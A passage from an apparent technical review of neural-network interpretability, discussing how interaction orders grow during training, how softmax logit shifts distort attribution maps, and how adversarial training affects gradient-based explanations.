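Reusing data doesn't help with x1·x2·x3 alone. Flipping the signs of x1 and x2 together leaves the product unchanged, so no transformation of it correlates with x1, and the same is true for x2 and x3. The theorem of Dandi and colleagues then implies that a network can't find any of the three features in a fixed number of steps, however large d is. The two original targets therefore still differ in difficulty, but the leap is not a reliable measure of difficulty when training reuses data.

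### Rising order in language models

In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) found a similar progression for natural language, even though it is far from a sum of products of independent bits. They made altered copies of a text collection, called clones, that preserve interactions among tokens only up to a chosen order. To make each clone, they trained a simplified transformer on the text and sampled new text from it. With n layers, this transformer can represent interactions up to order 2^(n−1) + 1, counting the predicted token, so 2, 4 and 6 layers give orders 3, 9 and 33.

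They then trained an ordinary BERT-style network on the original TinyStories collection and tested it on the clones at different points in training. For about the first 6,000 steps, its loss was nearly the same on all of them. The loss then stopped improving on the order-3 clone, and after about 30,000 steps it stopped improving on the order-9 clone. On the order-33 clone, it was still improving at 100,000 steps. A small GPT-style model showed the same sequence.

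The network therefore used higher-order patterns in the text later in training. The measurement concerns interactions in the data, not in the network's output function, and the sampling may leave unwanted correlations in the clones. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports related evidence from correlations between models' predictions and n-gram probabilities, which are estimates of how likely the next word is given the previous n − 1 words. Models of three architectures passed through similar n-gram phases, for n up to 5. But using a longer context does not necessarily involve a higher-order interaction, because several words can each contribute separately.

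### AND interactions and OR interactions

Zhang's group measures interactions in the network itself by applying the masking formula to one input at a time. Since some combinations of features are redundant, they divide the output v on each masked input into two parts:

v_and = v/2 + γ and v_or = v/2 − γ

The masking formula applied to v_and gives AND interactions, which contribute only when all of their features are present. For v_or, the researchers swap the roles of masked and unmasked features and reverse the sign. This gives OR interactions, which contribute when at least one of their features is present. The researchers choose a γ for each masked input to minimize the sum of the absolute values of all the interactions.

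When two bits are both 1, representing their OR with AND interactions alone takes an interaction of 1 for each bit and −1 for the pair. If OR interactions are also allowed, a single one of 1 is enough. In a film review with the words "disappointing" and "uninspiring", either word may be enough to signal a negative opinion.

*Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) relies on two theorems to justify this kind of explanation. Under the matching theorem, which extends a property of the masking formula, the active AND and OR interactions add up to the network's output on each of the 2^n masked versions of an input. This is true of any function, even an untrained network, because there are at least as many interaction values as outputs to match. The theorem is useful only if a small number of interactions can nearly reproduce those outputs.

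The sparsity theorem limits the number of AND interactions larger than a threshold τ to the order of n^ξ/τ, where ξ was between 1.9 and 2.2 in practice. It requires that the network has no interactions above some order, that its average output rises as more features are revealed, and that the output doesn't fall too fast when features are masked. A trained classifier may meet these conditions, but there is no reason to expect an untrained network to meet the second.

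Ren and colleagues conclude that the interactions are the network's basic inference patterns. This goes further than the theorems, which are about the network's outputs on masked inputs. For example, the three circuits for AND in the first section have identical interactions but work differently inside.

### Two phases of training

In *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN* (2024), Zhang, Lin and colleagues used this method to follow networks through training. Before training, most of the interaction strength was at medium orders. In the first phase, medium- and high-order interactions weakened and low-order interactions strengthened. In the second phase, interactions of gradually higher order appeared. The gap between test loss and training loss was small throughout the first phase and began to widen soon after the second started.

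Ren and colleagues repeated the measurements with AlexNet and VGG on images, BERT on film reviews and DGCNN on 3D point clouds. They used ten features per input (image patches, words or clusters of points) and averaged over 50 test inputs. They used the log-odds of the correct class as the output. They counted an interaction as salient if its absolute value was at least 0.03 times the average change in output between a complete input and a fully masked one.

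The starting distribution follows largely from the masking formula, which produces a peak at medium orders even from pure noise. Suppose an untrained network's outputs on different masked inputs are independent noise with variance σ². An interaction of order k adds and subtracts 2^k of these outputs, so its variance is 2^k·σ² and its typical size is 2^(k/2)·σ. With ten features, there are 10 possible interactions of order 1, 210 of order 6 and one of order 10. Multiplying each count by the typical size gives totals of about 14σ, 1,680σ and 32σ. Across all orders, the total is largest at order 6.

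The first phase may also remove fewer interactions than it seems to. The threshold rises with the network's output, and Ren and colleagues divide the strengths at each epoch (one pass through the training data) by a measure of their overall size. Suppose the network's outputs on complete and masked inputs differ by 0.1 on average before training and by 10 afterwards. An interaction of 0.02 is salient at first, when the threshold is 0.003, but disappears from the graph when the threshold reaches 0.3, even if its strength hasn't changed. Unnormalized strengths at a fixed threshold would show whether training removes the initial interactions or only adds much larger ones.

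The second phase is partly a result of the experimental design as well. To make overfitting more visible, the researchers gave random labels to 1% of the training examples in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 5% in CUB-200, a set of bird photographs. A network can fit a random label only by memorizing the example. But they don't mention adding label noise to the film reviews or the point clouds, where the same two phases appeared.

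### A model of falling noise

To explain the second phase, Ren and colleagues treat training as a gradual reduction of noise. They take the interactions of the fully trained network as the target and ask which weights would fit its outputs best if each interaction also carried noise with variance 2^k·σ². If the noise terms are independent, the quantity to minimize is

average squared error + Σ over T of 2^|T|·σ²·w_T²

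where w_T is the weight of the interaction among the features in T. This is a ridge penalty that doubles with each order. It is very close to the penalty from rescaled dropout at a rate of 0.5, which is 2^k − 1 for a product of k features.

A simplified case shows the effect. Suppose the final network has just one AND interaction, of order k and size 1. Random masking leaves all k of its features visible with probability 2^(−k), so the error is 2^(−k)·(1 − w)² and the penalty is 2^k·σ²·w². The best weight is

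w = 1/(1 + 4^k·σ²)

| Order | σ² = 0.1 | σ² = 0.01 | σ² = 0.001 | σ² = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 1 |

As the noise falls, low-order interactions approach their final size first. For the general case, Ren and colleagues derive a formula for the weights and check numerically that the advantage of low-order interactions shrinks as σ² decreases. They explain the first phase as the network moving from random interactions to the best solution under high noise.

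### Testing the model

The model's distributions matched the measured ones well, but the researchers chose σ² for each epoch to give the best match, and they acknowledge that they don't know how it depends on training time. The model therefore can't predict when a three-way interaction will appear. It also doesn't predict which interactions the final network will have, since it takes them as given.

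The match is still some evidence, because a single number per epoch has to fit the strengths at all orders. But a penalty proportional to 1.5^k or k² would also favour low orders, so a good match supports the factor 2^k only if such alternatives fit worse.

The independence assumption is also hard to defend. In the masking formula, the values for feature 1 and for the pair {1,2} both use v({1}) and v(∅), but with opposite signs. If the outputs have independent noise, the two interactions have a correlation of −0.71.

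A more basic difficulty is that noise added to the outputs doesn't penalize any weight, since it raises the squared error by the same amount whatever the weights are. The penalty arises because, in the model, the noise multiplies the weights, which is an extra assumption about how random parameters affect a network.

Abbe's theory allows a sharper test because its predictions can differ from those of the noise model. Suppose the target contains x1, x2, x3, x4, x1·x2·x3·x4 and x5·x6·x7, with unequal coefficients. Once the network has learned the main effects, the four-way product adds no new features, while x5·x6·x7 adds three. The leap argument therefore predicts that, in one-pass training, the network learns the four-way interaction first. The noise model depends only on an interaction's order, so it predicts that the three-way interaction comes first. Nobody seems to have run this experiment,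 although it needs only a small network and artificial data.

### The same product with two baselines

The distribution over orders also depends on what replaces a masked feature. Ren and colleagues used a mask token for words, the centre of the cluster for points, and zero for image patches. They masked the patches after the first or second layer rather than in the image.

Suppose a network computes x1·x2·x3, and we explain its output of 1 at (1,1,1). With a baseline of 0 for each feature, there is one interaction of order 3, with a value of 1. With a baseline of −1, the masked output is −1 and the AND interactions are:

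| Order | Number of interactions | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | −4 | −12 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 8 |

These also give 1 when added to the masked output. Most of their strength cancels out, which Zhang's group elsewhere treats as a sign of noise, yet the network computes the same function as before. Using the same baseline to compare epochs avoids part of this problem, but which orders seem to grow may still depend on the baseline. An additive function has no interactions under any fixed baseline, so it is safer to claim that a network has moved beyond main effects than to claim an exact mix of orders.

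### Do high-order interactions generalize worse?

The group thinks low-order interactions tend to hold for new data, while high-order ones are more often overfitted. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing the salient interactions in training and test examples of the same class. They found less overlap at higher orders, as measured by the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared interactions divided by the number found in either set.

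Some of that difference could come from measurement. The same noise in the outputs produces four times as much variance in an order-5 interaction as in an order-3 one, so high-order interactions would be harder to find twice even if the network used them consistently.

Whether high-order interactions generalize also depends on the task. If the target is x1·x2·x3, only the three-way interaction generalizes. In the group's experiments, test accuracy kept rising in the second phase, so the network was learning useful patterns along with overfitted ones. Modular addition is a more extreme case, where a network can start performing well on new examples long after it has fitted its training data.

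Two later papers using the same approach refine the claim. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) separates the phases by the loss gap and again finds mainly low-order interactions while the gap is near zero. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (2025) reports that high-order interactions with opposing effects develop for some training examples but not for others. An average over 50 inputs can hide this difference, and two people asking about different inputs to the same network may need explanations of different complexity.

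No group outside this line of work seems to have replicated the two phases using masking. Rende and colleagues provide independent evidence for the rise in order, but their experiments with clones don't test whether training first removes medium- and high-order interactions.

### Fine-tuning large language models

The most recent extension covers supervised fine-tuning, which trains an existing language model further on example answers. In *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tracked interactions between words in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on data covering emotions, law and general instructions, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

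The researchers sorted interactions into those that fine-tuning removed, those that persisted and those that were new. Early in fine-tuning, for example within the first 1,000 steps, the models lost many interactions, mostly higher-order ones whose positive and negative effects largely cancelled. The interactions that persisted were mostly low-order and supported the correct answer. With further training, new high-order interactions appeared as the gap between training and test loss grew. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly removes noise and rarely adds reliable interactions.

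The definitions bias the results towards this conclusion. An interaction counts as persisting only if it stays on the list at every step, and anything else on the current list counts as new. If an original interaction drops just below the threshold once and then returns, it counts as new from then on. High-order interactions are the most sensitive to noise, so they are the most likely to move back and forth across the threshold.

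The test of reliability has a similar weakness. It counts an interaction as generalizable if a language model with a different architecture has the same interaction with the same sign. If the second model hasn't had the same fine-tuning, it will lack much of what the first model just learned, including the useful parts. Comparing performance on new examples with and without the new interactions would give better evidence.

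Both this paper and Ren and colleagues propose using the order of interactions to decide when to stop training. The loss on held-out data can already be used to detect overfitting in the model as a whole, and it takes less computation. Ren and colleagues needed 35 to 40 seconds to compute all the interactions for one input with ten features. The interaction method could add to this by identifying the particular examples that a network has begun to overfit.

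### Explaining the same network at two checkpoints

Developers often save copies of a network, called checkpoints, during training. Suppose a network learns x1 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3 one term at a time, and we explain the role of x2 for the input (1,1,1) at three checkpoints. We compute Shapley values by averaging the output over the masked features, with each equally likely to be 1 or −1. If x2 had only a main effect, flipping it from 1 to −1 would lower the output by twice its Shapley value.

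| Learned so far | Shapley value of x2 | Expected fall if x2 had only a main effect | Actual fall when x2 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 + x1·x2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| x1 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3 | 0.83 | 1.67 | 4 |

At the first checkpoint, one number per feature is a complete explanation. At the second, the explanation also needs the pair interaction, and at the third it also needs the three-way interaction. A user who still read the Shapley values as separate effects would underestimate the fall by half at the second checkpoint and by more than half at the third.

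Stopping training at the first checkpoint would keep the explanation simple, but the network would miss two thirds of the variance in the target. The later interactions are real in this example. With noisy labels, some of them might be overfitted, but an explanation of the network would still have to include them because they affect its outputs.

A lender that has shown an additive explanation to be accurate for one checkpoint therefore can't assume it will still be accurate after further training. The lender has to repeat the check that Enouen and Liu proposed, fitting an additive model to the network's predictions, for the checkpoint it uses.

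## The loss function of an image classifier's last layer

The loss function scores a model's errors during training. The usual loss for image classifiers doesn't fully determine the logits (the class scores before they are converted to probabilities). Most explanation methods explain a logit, so two classifiers can give every image the same probabilities and still get very different explanations.

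In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of the loss by training only the final classifier of each network. They froze the backbone, which turns an image into internal features and makes up almost the entire network. They then trained the classifier on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, once with softmax cross-entropy and once with binary cross-entropy. Accuracy was about the same, but explanations of the classifier trained with binary cross-entropy were usually much better at locating the right object.

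### A shift that softmax ignores

Softmax turns the logits f1, …, fK into probabilities:

p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

Softmax cross-entropy is −log of the correct class's probability, which is the exponential of that class's logit divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Adding the same number to all the logits multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities and the loss don't change. The number can be different for every image.

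A linear final classifier has one weight vector w_k per class. If a_i stands for the internal features at position i in the image, then, leaving out constants,

f_k = Σ_i w_k·a_i

and a natural explanation credits position i with w_k·a_i. Adding one vector v to every class's weights adds v·a_i to this credit for every class. The predictions stay the same, but every class's attribution map has the same extra map added to it.

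Suppose a picture shows a cat on the left and a dog on the right, and the classifier has three classes. The next table adds 4 to every contribution.

| Class | Left, right | Logit | Probability | Left, right after the shift | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2, −1 | 1 | 0.49 | 6, 3 | 9 | 0.49 |
| Dog | −1, 2 | 1 | 0.49 | 3, 6 | 9 | 0.49 |
| Car | −1, −1 | −2 | 0.02 | 3, 3 | 6 | 0.02 |

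Before the shift, all the positive attribution for "cat" is on the cat. Afterwards, a third of it is on the dog.

Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. It converts each logit into a probability with 1/(1 + exp(−f)) and adds up the K losses. If the label is "cat", the shift raises this loss from 1.75 to 15.0, because the predicted probabilities for "dog" and "car" also rise close to 1. The softmax loss is 0.72 both before and after the shift.

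Gairola and colleagues built two classifiers that differ only by such a shift. They explained the class "bighorn" for both with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs. Localisation, the share of positive attribution that falls on the right part of the picture, was 65.7% for one classifier and 11.9% for the other.

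The problem extends beyond the last layer's weights. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) pointed out that adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the loss and its gradients unchanged. But it changes each logit's gradient with respect to the pixels by the gradient of g, which can be anything. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG19. After the alteration, heatmaps for the logits highlighted the upper left corner instead of the relevant area, but heatmaps for the probabilities didn't change.

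### The effect of the loss on localisation

The main experiments covered backbones trained with labels, with three label-free methods (MoCo v2, BYOL and DINO), and with image captions (CLIP). Most used ResNet-50, a convolutional network. The explanation methods included LRP, integrated gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline) and LIME (which fits a linear model to the outputs on altered images).

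The main measure of localisation was the grid pointing game. It tiles nine photographs of different classes into one picture and measures the share of each class's positive attribution that falls on that class's photograph. A map that spreads its attribution evenly scores 11.1%. The next table gives the results for ordinary ResNet-50 backbones explained with LRP.

| Pre-training | Accuracy, softmax (%) | Accuracy, binary (%) | Localisation, softmax (%) | Localisation, binary (%) |
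|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 67.5 | 66.9 | 50 | 80 |
| BYOL | 70.1 | 69.3 | 48 | 66 |
| DINO | 71.2 | 70.6 | 52 | 92 |
| With labels | 75.5 | 75.6 | 9 | 32 |

With CLIP, localisation rose from 19% to 51%. The gains were also large for B-cos networks, which are designed so that each pixel's contribution can be read off directly. Their localisation rose from 15% to 87% with labelled pre-training.

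Gairola and colleagues conclude that how the last layer is trained matters more than how the model is pre-trained. This fits the B-cos results, but not the table. With binary cross-entropy, localisation ranges from 32% to 92% depending on the pre-training, a larger difference than any gain from changing the loss.

They also tested ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The next table shows how much localisation changed, in percentage points, when binary cross-entropy replaced softmax cross-entropy. CausalX masks parts of the image and measures the effects, CGW1 passes relevance back through the attention layers, and Rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers.

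| Pre-training | Accuracy, softmax → binary (%) | CausalX | CGW1 | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 73.2 → 72.8 | +0.7 | +15.7 | +0.4 |
| DINO | 77.2 → 77.6 | +5.3 | +11.7 | +4.8 |
| MoCo v3 | 76.3 → 75.1 | +3.8 | +4.4 | +3.3 |

The differences in the Rollout column are puzzling. As described here, Rollout only multiplies the attention matrices, which belong to the frozen backbone, so it should give the same map for both classifiers and all classes. The differences must come from something this description leaves out.

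The energy pointing game uses ordinary photographs and measures the share of positive attribution that falls inside the box annotators drew around an object. For CGW1, binary cross-entropy raised this score by only 0.2 to 1.1 points overall, and by 1.5 to 2.3 points for objects that fill less than a quarter of the image. These small gains would make sense if the softmax classifier's maps contain a component that all classes share. A component that highlights any object barely lowers the score when there is only one object, but in a grid of nine it puts most of the attribution in the wrong place.

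With ordinary ResNet-50 backbones, binary cross-entropy did not consistently improve localisation for two of the methods, GradCAM (a heatmap from the last convolutional layer) and the product of input and gradient.

### Classifiers with several layers

A linear classifier's logits are additive in the backbone's features, so modeling a class that depends on two features occurring together requires more layers. Gairola and colleagues therefore also trained classifiers with two and three layers, using binary cross-entropy.

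The result depended on the type of layer. B-cos layers multiply each unit's output by a power of the cosine similarity between its input and its weights, which encourages the weights to align with the input during training. With three of these layers on an ordinary DINO backbone, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.1%, and localisation with integrated gradients rose from 70% to 89%. The gain was smaller for BYOL, from 83% to 85%.

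Conventional layers also raised accuracy, but on ImageNet they often lowered grid localisation. On COCO, where a photograph can contain several labelled objects, they usually improved the box-based score. So a more accurate classifier doesn't necessarily have better-localised explanations, and a single localisation measure isn't enough to judge the extra layers.

### Does the shift explain the difference?

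Gairola and colleagues offer the softmax shift as a hypothesis. Their two equivalent classifiers prove that a shift can ruin localisation, but they don't prove that ordinary training produces a harmful shift.

For one training example, the gradient of the softmax loss with respect to class k's weights is (p_k − y_k)·a, where p_k is the predicted probability of class k, y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and a is the vector of the image's internal features. The probabilities and the labels each add up to 1, so the gradients add up to zero over the classes. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the average of the class weight vectors. With random starting weights and 1,000 classes, this average starts near zero and stays there.

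Gairola and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that scales the steps for each weight separately, so the steps no longer cancel and the average can drift. Weight decay would have pulled the average back, but they applied none to the final classifiers. The loss does not determine the shift, which therefore depends on the optimiser and the starting weights.

A simple test would be to subtract the average weight vector from each class's weight vector in the softmax classifier and measure localisation again. The predictions would stay the same. If localisation rose to the binary classifier's level, the shift would explain the difference. The paper doesn't report this test.

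Subtracting the average might well leave a gap between the two losses, because zero means something different under each. With softmax, a dog's fur can still get a positive attribution for "cat", because fur may make "cat" more likely than the average ImageNet class, which could be a vehicle or a tool. Binary cross-entropy treats every dog photograph as a negative example for "cat", which pushes the dog's contribution below zero. The localisation scores count only positive attributions, so binary cross-entropy would raise them even if the softmax classifier had no arbitrary shift.

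### Localisation and faithfulness

A high localisation score shows that an explanation matches people's judgement of where the object is, but it doesn't show that the model used the object.

Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, describe a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on photographs in which waterbirds always appeared near water and landbirds always on land. The model was 98% accurate on such pictures but only 41% accurate when the backgrounds were swapped. By their measure, the background accounted for 46% of the prediction score on average. A faithful explanation of this model therefore has to highlight the background. A map that stayed inside the bird's outline would get a perfect box score but would not show the reason for the errors.

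The grid pointing game avoids part of this problem, because each photograph's background counts as part of the correct cell. But a grid of nine photographs is unlike anything in the training data, so a network may process it differently. The researchers also built each model's grids from the photographs it classified correctly with the most confidence, so the two classifiers may have been tested on different photographs. They discarded maps with no positive attribution because the score is undefined for them.

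Pixel deletion is closer to a test of faithfulness. It removes the pixels that an explanation ranks as least important and checks whether the prediction holds. The advantage of binary cross-entropy was less consistent on this test. For ordinary ResNet-50 backbones, only LRP did consistently better with it, and results for the other methods were mixed.

Even a clear result would be hard to interpret, because a classifier that tolerates missing pixels does well regardless of how good its explanation is. Srinivas and Fleuret noticed this problem when comparing models, so they used the maps from several models to delete pixels for one fixed model. They also recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy rather than in a logit, because the change in a logit includes the arbitrary shift.

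### Equal probabilities, different logits

Gairola and colleagues call their two shifted classifiers functionally equivalent, which seems to put the explanation method at fault. In 2017, Mukund Sundararajan and co-authors proposed the axiom of implementation invariance, under which two networks that give the same output for every input should get the same attributions. Integrated gradients satisfies this axiom.

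The two classifiers don't test this axiom, because they give the same probabilities but different logits. In the cat-and-dog example, the logit for "cat" is 1 in one classifier and 9 in the other, so accurate explanations of the two logits have to differ. If we explain the probability instead, a method that satisfies the axiom gives both classifiers the same attributions.

Explaining a logit is different from explaining the prediction, so anyone producing an explanation must choose which output to explain, just as they must choose a baseline. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017), integrated gradients with a zero baseline gave different maps for two digit classifiers with identical outputs, because zero represented black in one and white in the other. Using a black image as the baseline for both removed the difference.

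### Explaining differences between logits

Because the shift is the same for all classes, it cancels when we subtract one logit from another. The probabilities depend only on these differences:

p_c = 1 / Σ_k exp(−(f_c − f_k))

Subtracting the average logit also works, because the shift changes the average by the same amount. In the cat-and-dog example, the shift then doesn't change the contributions from the left and right halves.

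| Explained output | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Cat minus dog | 3 | −3 |
| Cat minus car | 3 | 0 |
| Cat minus the average of the three classes | 2 | −1 |

Setpal and Liu prove this for attribution maps that add up to the logits. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) uses a similar contrast to protect heatmaps against a model deliberately trained to produce misleading ones. Even with the shift removed, the correct explanation depends on which classes are being compared, so a person who wants an explanation has to specify the comparison. The dog's half of the picture counts against "cat" when the alternative is "dog" but is irrelevant when the alternative is "car".

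Comparing a class with the average may be of little use when there are many classes. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, found that this comparison gave almost the same heatmaps as the plain logit on a classifier of 200 bird species. They attribute this to the small factor that scales the other classes' maps, but an average of 199 maps is small only if the maps are small or largely cancel. They had fine-tuned the network with a form of gradient descent that preserves the average weight vector, so we would expect cancellation.

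A more useful comparison, from the Wang and Wang (2022) method that Eriksson and colleagues set out to reproduce, weights the other classes by their probabilities. The gradient version of this method explains the log-odds of the chosen class against all the others. In one test, they took pictures with two plausible species and blurred everything except the regions that supported the less likely one. Its probability relative to the other species was 0.29 on the full pictures, 0.46 with regions from ordinary GradCAM, and 0.76 with regions from the weighted version. The test favors the weighted method because it measures how well the regions distinguish the two species, but users often want to know what distinguishes them.

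The choice of output also affects interactions. Suppose two classes have logits x1 + x2 and 0, and we add x1·x2 to both. The probabilities don't change, but at (1,1), with baseline (0,0), the interaction in the first logit rises from 0 to 1. The difference between the logits has no interaction in either case. A softmax classifier's individual logits therefore can't show whether its predictions rely on interactions. (Ren and colleagues, who tracked interactions during training, avoided this problem by using the log-odds of the correct class.)

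With three or more classes, log-odds can introduce interactions that the logits don't have. If the logits are 0, 2·x1 and 2·x2, every logit and every difference between two logits is additive, but the log-odds of the first class have an interaction of 0.87 at (1,1). Differences between pairs of logits are therefore a safer way to check whether a classifier is additive.

Even an additive model can mislead when it has several classes. *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2018) shows six sets of shape functions for a problem with one feature and three classes. In one set all the curves rise, in another they all fall, and in a third they oscillate, but all six models make identical predictions. The paper proposes adjusting the curves after training so that they rise and fall with the class probabilities, without changing any prediction.

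Language models also use softmax to choose the next token, so their logits have the same ambiguity. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) trains a method to find the parts of a language model that matter for an output. It compares three training losses, and the difference between logits generally worked best. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) uses log-probabilities, but describes the gradients of individual logits as the more usual choice for explanations.

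### Why logit gradients often look sensible

If the loss allows a logit's gradient to be almost anything, it is surprising that gradients often highlight relevant pixels. Srinivas and Fleuret read exp(f_k) as an unnormalised estimate of how likely an image is to occur together with class k. The function g then changes the image's overall estimated likelihood without changing the probabilities the classifier assigns to the classes. They propose that gradients look meaningful when this implicit model resembles the real distribution of images.

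They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A network trained without extra terms reached 78.0% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 72.2% with a term that brought the network's implicit model closer to the data, to 74.9% with a term that pushed it further away, and to 76.6% with a penalty on large gradients. In a deletion test that measured accuracy, the gradients of the "closer" and penalty networks identified unimportant pixels best, and those of the "further" network did worst.

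The most striking result came from using all the gradients to explain the standard network. Gradients from the first and third networks were better at finding pixels that the standard network could do without than its own gradients were. Part of the benefit may therefore come from finding pixels that matter little to any reasonable classifier, rather than from describing one particular model. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to explain predictions, or, if people must use them, recommend networks trained with one of the two helpful terms. (The gradient penalty may also be related to the clearer gradients of adversarially trained models.)

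Gradients of the loss avoid the shift but have other weaknesses. They are close to zero when the classifier is very confident, so small irregularities from training can dominate them. A tiny, rapid ripple in the loss can also change the gradient a lot while barely changing the loss itself.

### A separate classifier for explanations

In *Beyond Softmax*, Oh and Noh (2025) keep the original softmax classifier for predictions and, only for explanations, train a copy of its final part with binary cross-entropy. The backbone stays frozen, so accuracy can't change.

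The gains in localisation were smaller and less consistent than in Gairola and colleagues' grids. On ImageNet, the share of images with both the right class and a good enough box rose from 47.7% to 49.4% for ResNet-50 with basic class activation maps, but fell from 41.1% to 40.3% with GradCAM. For VGG-16 with GradCAM, it rose from 37.0% to 44.7%. Another test keeps only the highlighted parts of an image and measures the drop in the class score. The drop shrank in 17 of 20 comparisons and grew in the other three.

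The more serious problem is that the explanation describes a classifier that didn't make the prediction. If the softmax classifier misclassifies a landbird as a waterbird because of the lake behind it, the binary classifier may rely less on the lake, and its map would then not show the cause of the error. Subtracting logits explains the classifier that made the prediction and doesn't require a second one.

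## Adversarial training and gradient-based explanations

Adversarial training changes all of a network's layers. Researchers developed it to defend classifiers against adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes too small for people to notice but that make the model give a wrong answer. It also makes gradient maps look much clearer. There is evidence that these maps describe adversarially trained networks better than the usual noisy maps describe ordinary ones. But an adversarially trained network is a different model, so its map doesn't explain the ordinary network's predictions.

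### Training on the worst nearby input

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss near each example:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, L for the loss and δ for a change to the input x with label y. The most common limit lets δ change each coordinate by at most ε, and another restricts the Euclidean length of δ. Each training step first searches for a harmful δ, usually by projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD takes several small steps that increase the loss and moves δ back inside the limit whenever it leaves. The algorithm then updates the weights to reduce the loss at x + δ.

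For a linear classifier, we can solve the inner problem exactly. If y is −1 or +1, the margin is y·(w1·x1 + … + wd·xd), and the classifier is right when the margin is positive. The worst change moves every coordinate by ε in the direction that hurts, which lowers the margin by

ε·(|w1| + … + |wd|)

Suppose x1 equals y, and each of 100 other features equals 0.1·y. One classifier uses only x1, and another spreads its weight over the 100 weak features.

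| | Weight 1 on x1 | Weight 0.1 on each weak feature |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of squared weights | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 1 | 10 |
| Worst margin at ε = 0.2 | 0.8 | −1 |

Ordinary training with a ridge penalty does not favor either classifier, but adversarial training strongly favors the first. Its penalty resembles the lasso's but is inside the loss, so with a hinge loss, for instance, it has no effect on an example once the worst margin exceeds 1. If the attacker's limit applied to the Euclidean length of δ instead, the margin would fall by ε times the Euclidean length of the weight vector, which is the same for both classifiers.

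### The cost in accuracy

Weak features can be very useful together. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analyses data in which x1 matches the label y with some probability, say 95%, and many other features are each only slightly correlated with y. If there are 10,000 of these weak features, each with mean 0.04·y and standard deviation 1, their average has the same sign as y more than 99% of the time. But an attacker who can shift each feature by 0.08 can reverse the sign of its mean, which reduces the accuracy of this average to below 1%.

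Against this attacker, adversarial training of a linear classifier gives the weak features zero weight. The classifier is then 95% accurate with or without an attack. More data would not remove the trade-off, because any classifier that is at least 99% accurate on this problem is at most 19% accurate under attack.

Real images show a similar pattern. On CIFAR-10, Tsipras and colleagues compared an ordinary network, which was 92.20% accurate, with networks trained to withstand changes of up to ε in each pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 1).

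| ε | Robust network, clean images (%) | Robust network, under attack (%) | Ordinary network, under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64 | 69.92 | 0.99 |
| 4/255 | 86.54 | 57.79 | 0.08 |
| 8/255 | 79.57 | 41.93 | 0.00 |

Mixing clean and attacked images during training recovered some of the lost accuracy on clean images. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, it raised clean accuracy to 84.72% but lowered accuracy under attack to 37.56%. With very few training examples, adversarial training could improve clean accuracy, especially on handwritten digits.

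In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) report that adversarial training lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 70.8% on ImageNette, a set of larger photographs. Someone who uses adversarial training to get clearer explanations may therefore have to accept many more errors.

### What a gradient map measures

An input-gradient map shows how fast the output, usually the logit of the predicted class, changes as each pixel changes slightly. The brightness of a pixel in the map shows the size of its derivative. For a linear classifier, the map is the weights. In the example with 10,000 weak features, the map correctly marks all of them for the ordinary classifier and only x1 for the robust classifier.

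For other functions, the gradient at a single point doesn't separate main effects from interactions. For example, x1·x2 and x1 + x2 both have gradient (1,1) at the point (1,1). At (1,−1), the gradient of the product is (−1,1), while the gradient of the sum is still (1,1). A single gradient map therefore can't show whether two pixels interact, however clear the map is.

Tsipras and colleagues plotted gradients of the loss for ordinary and robust networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise, while the robust networks' gradients matched edges and other visible parts of the objects. The researchers also changed images along the gradient by much more than the limit used in training. For robust networks, this often made the image look like another class.

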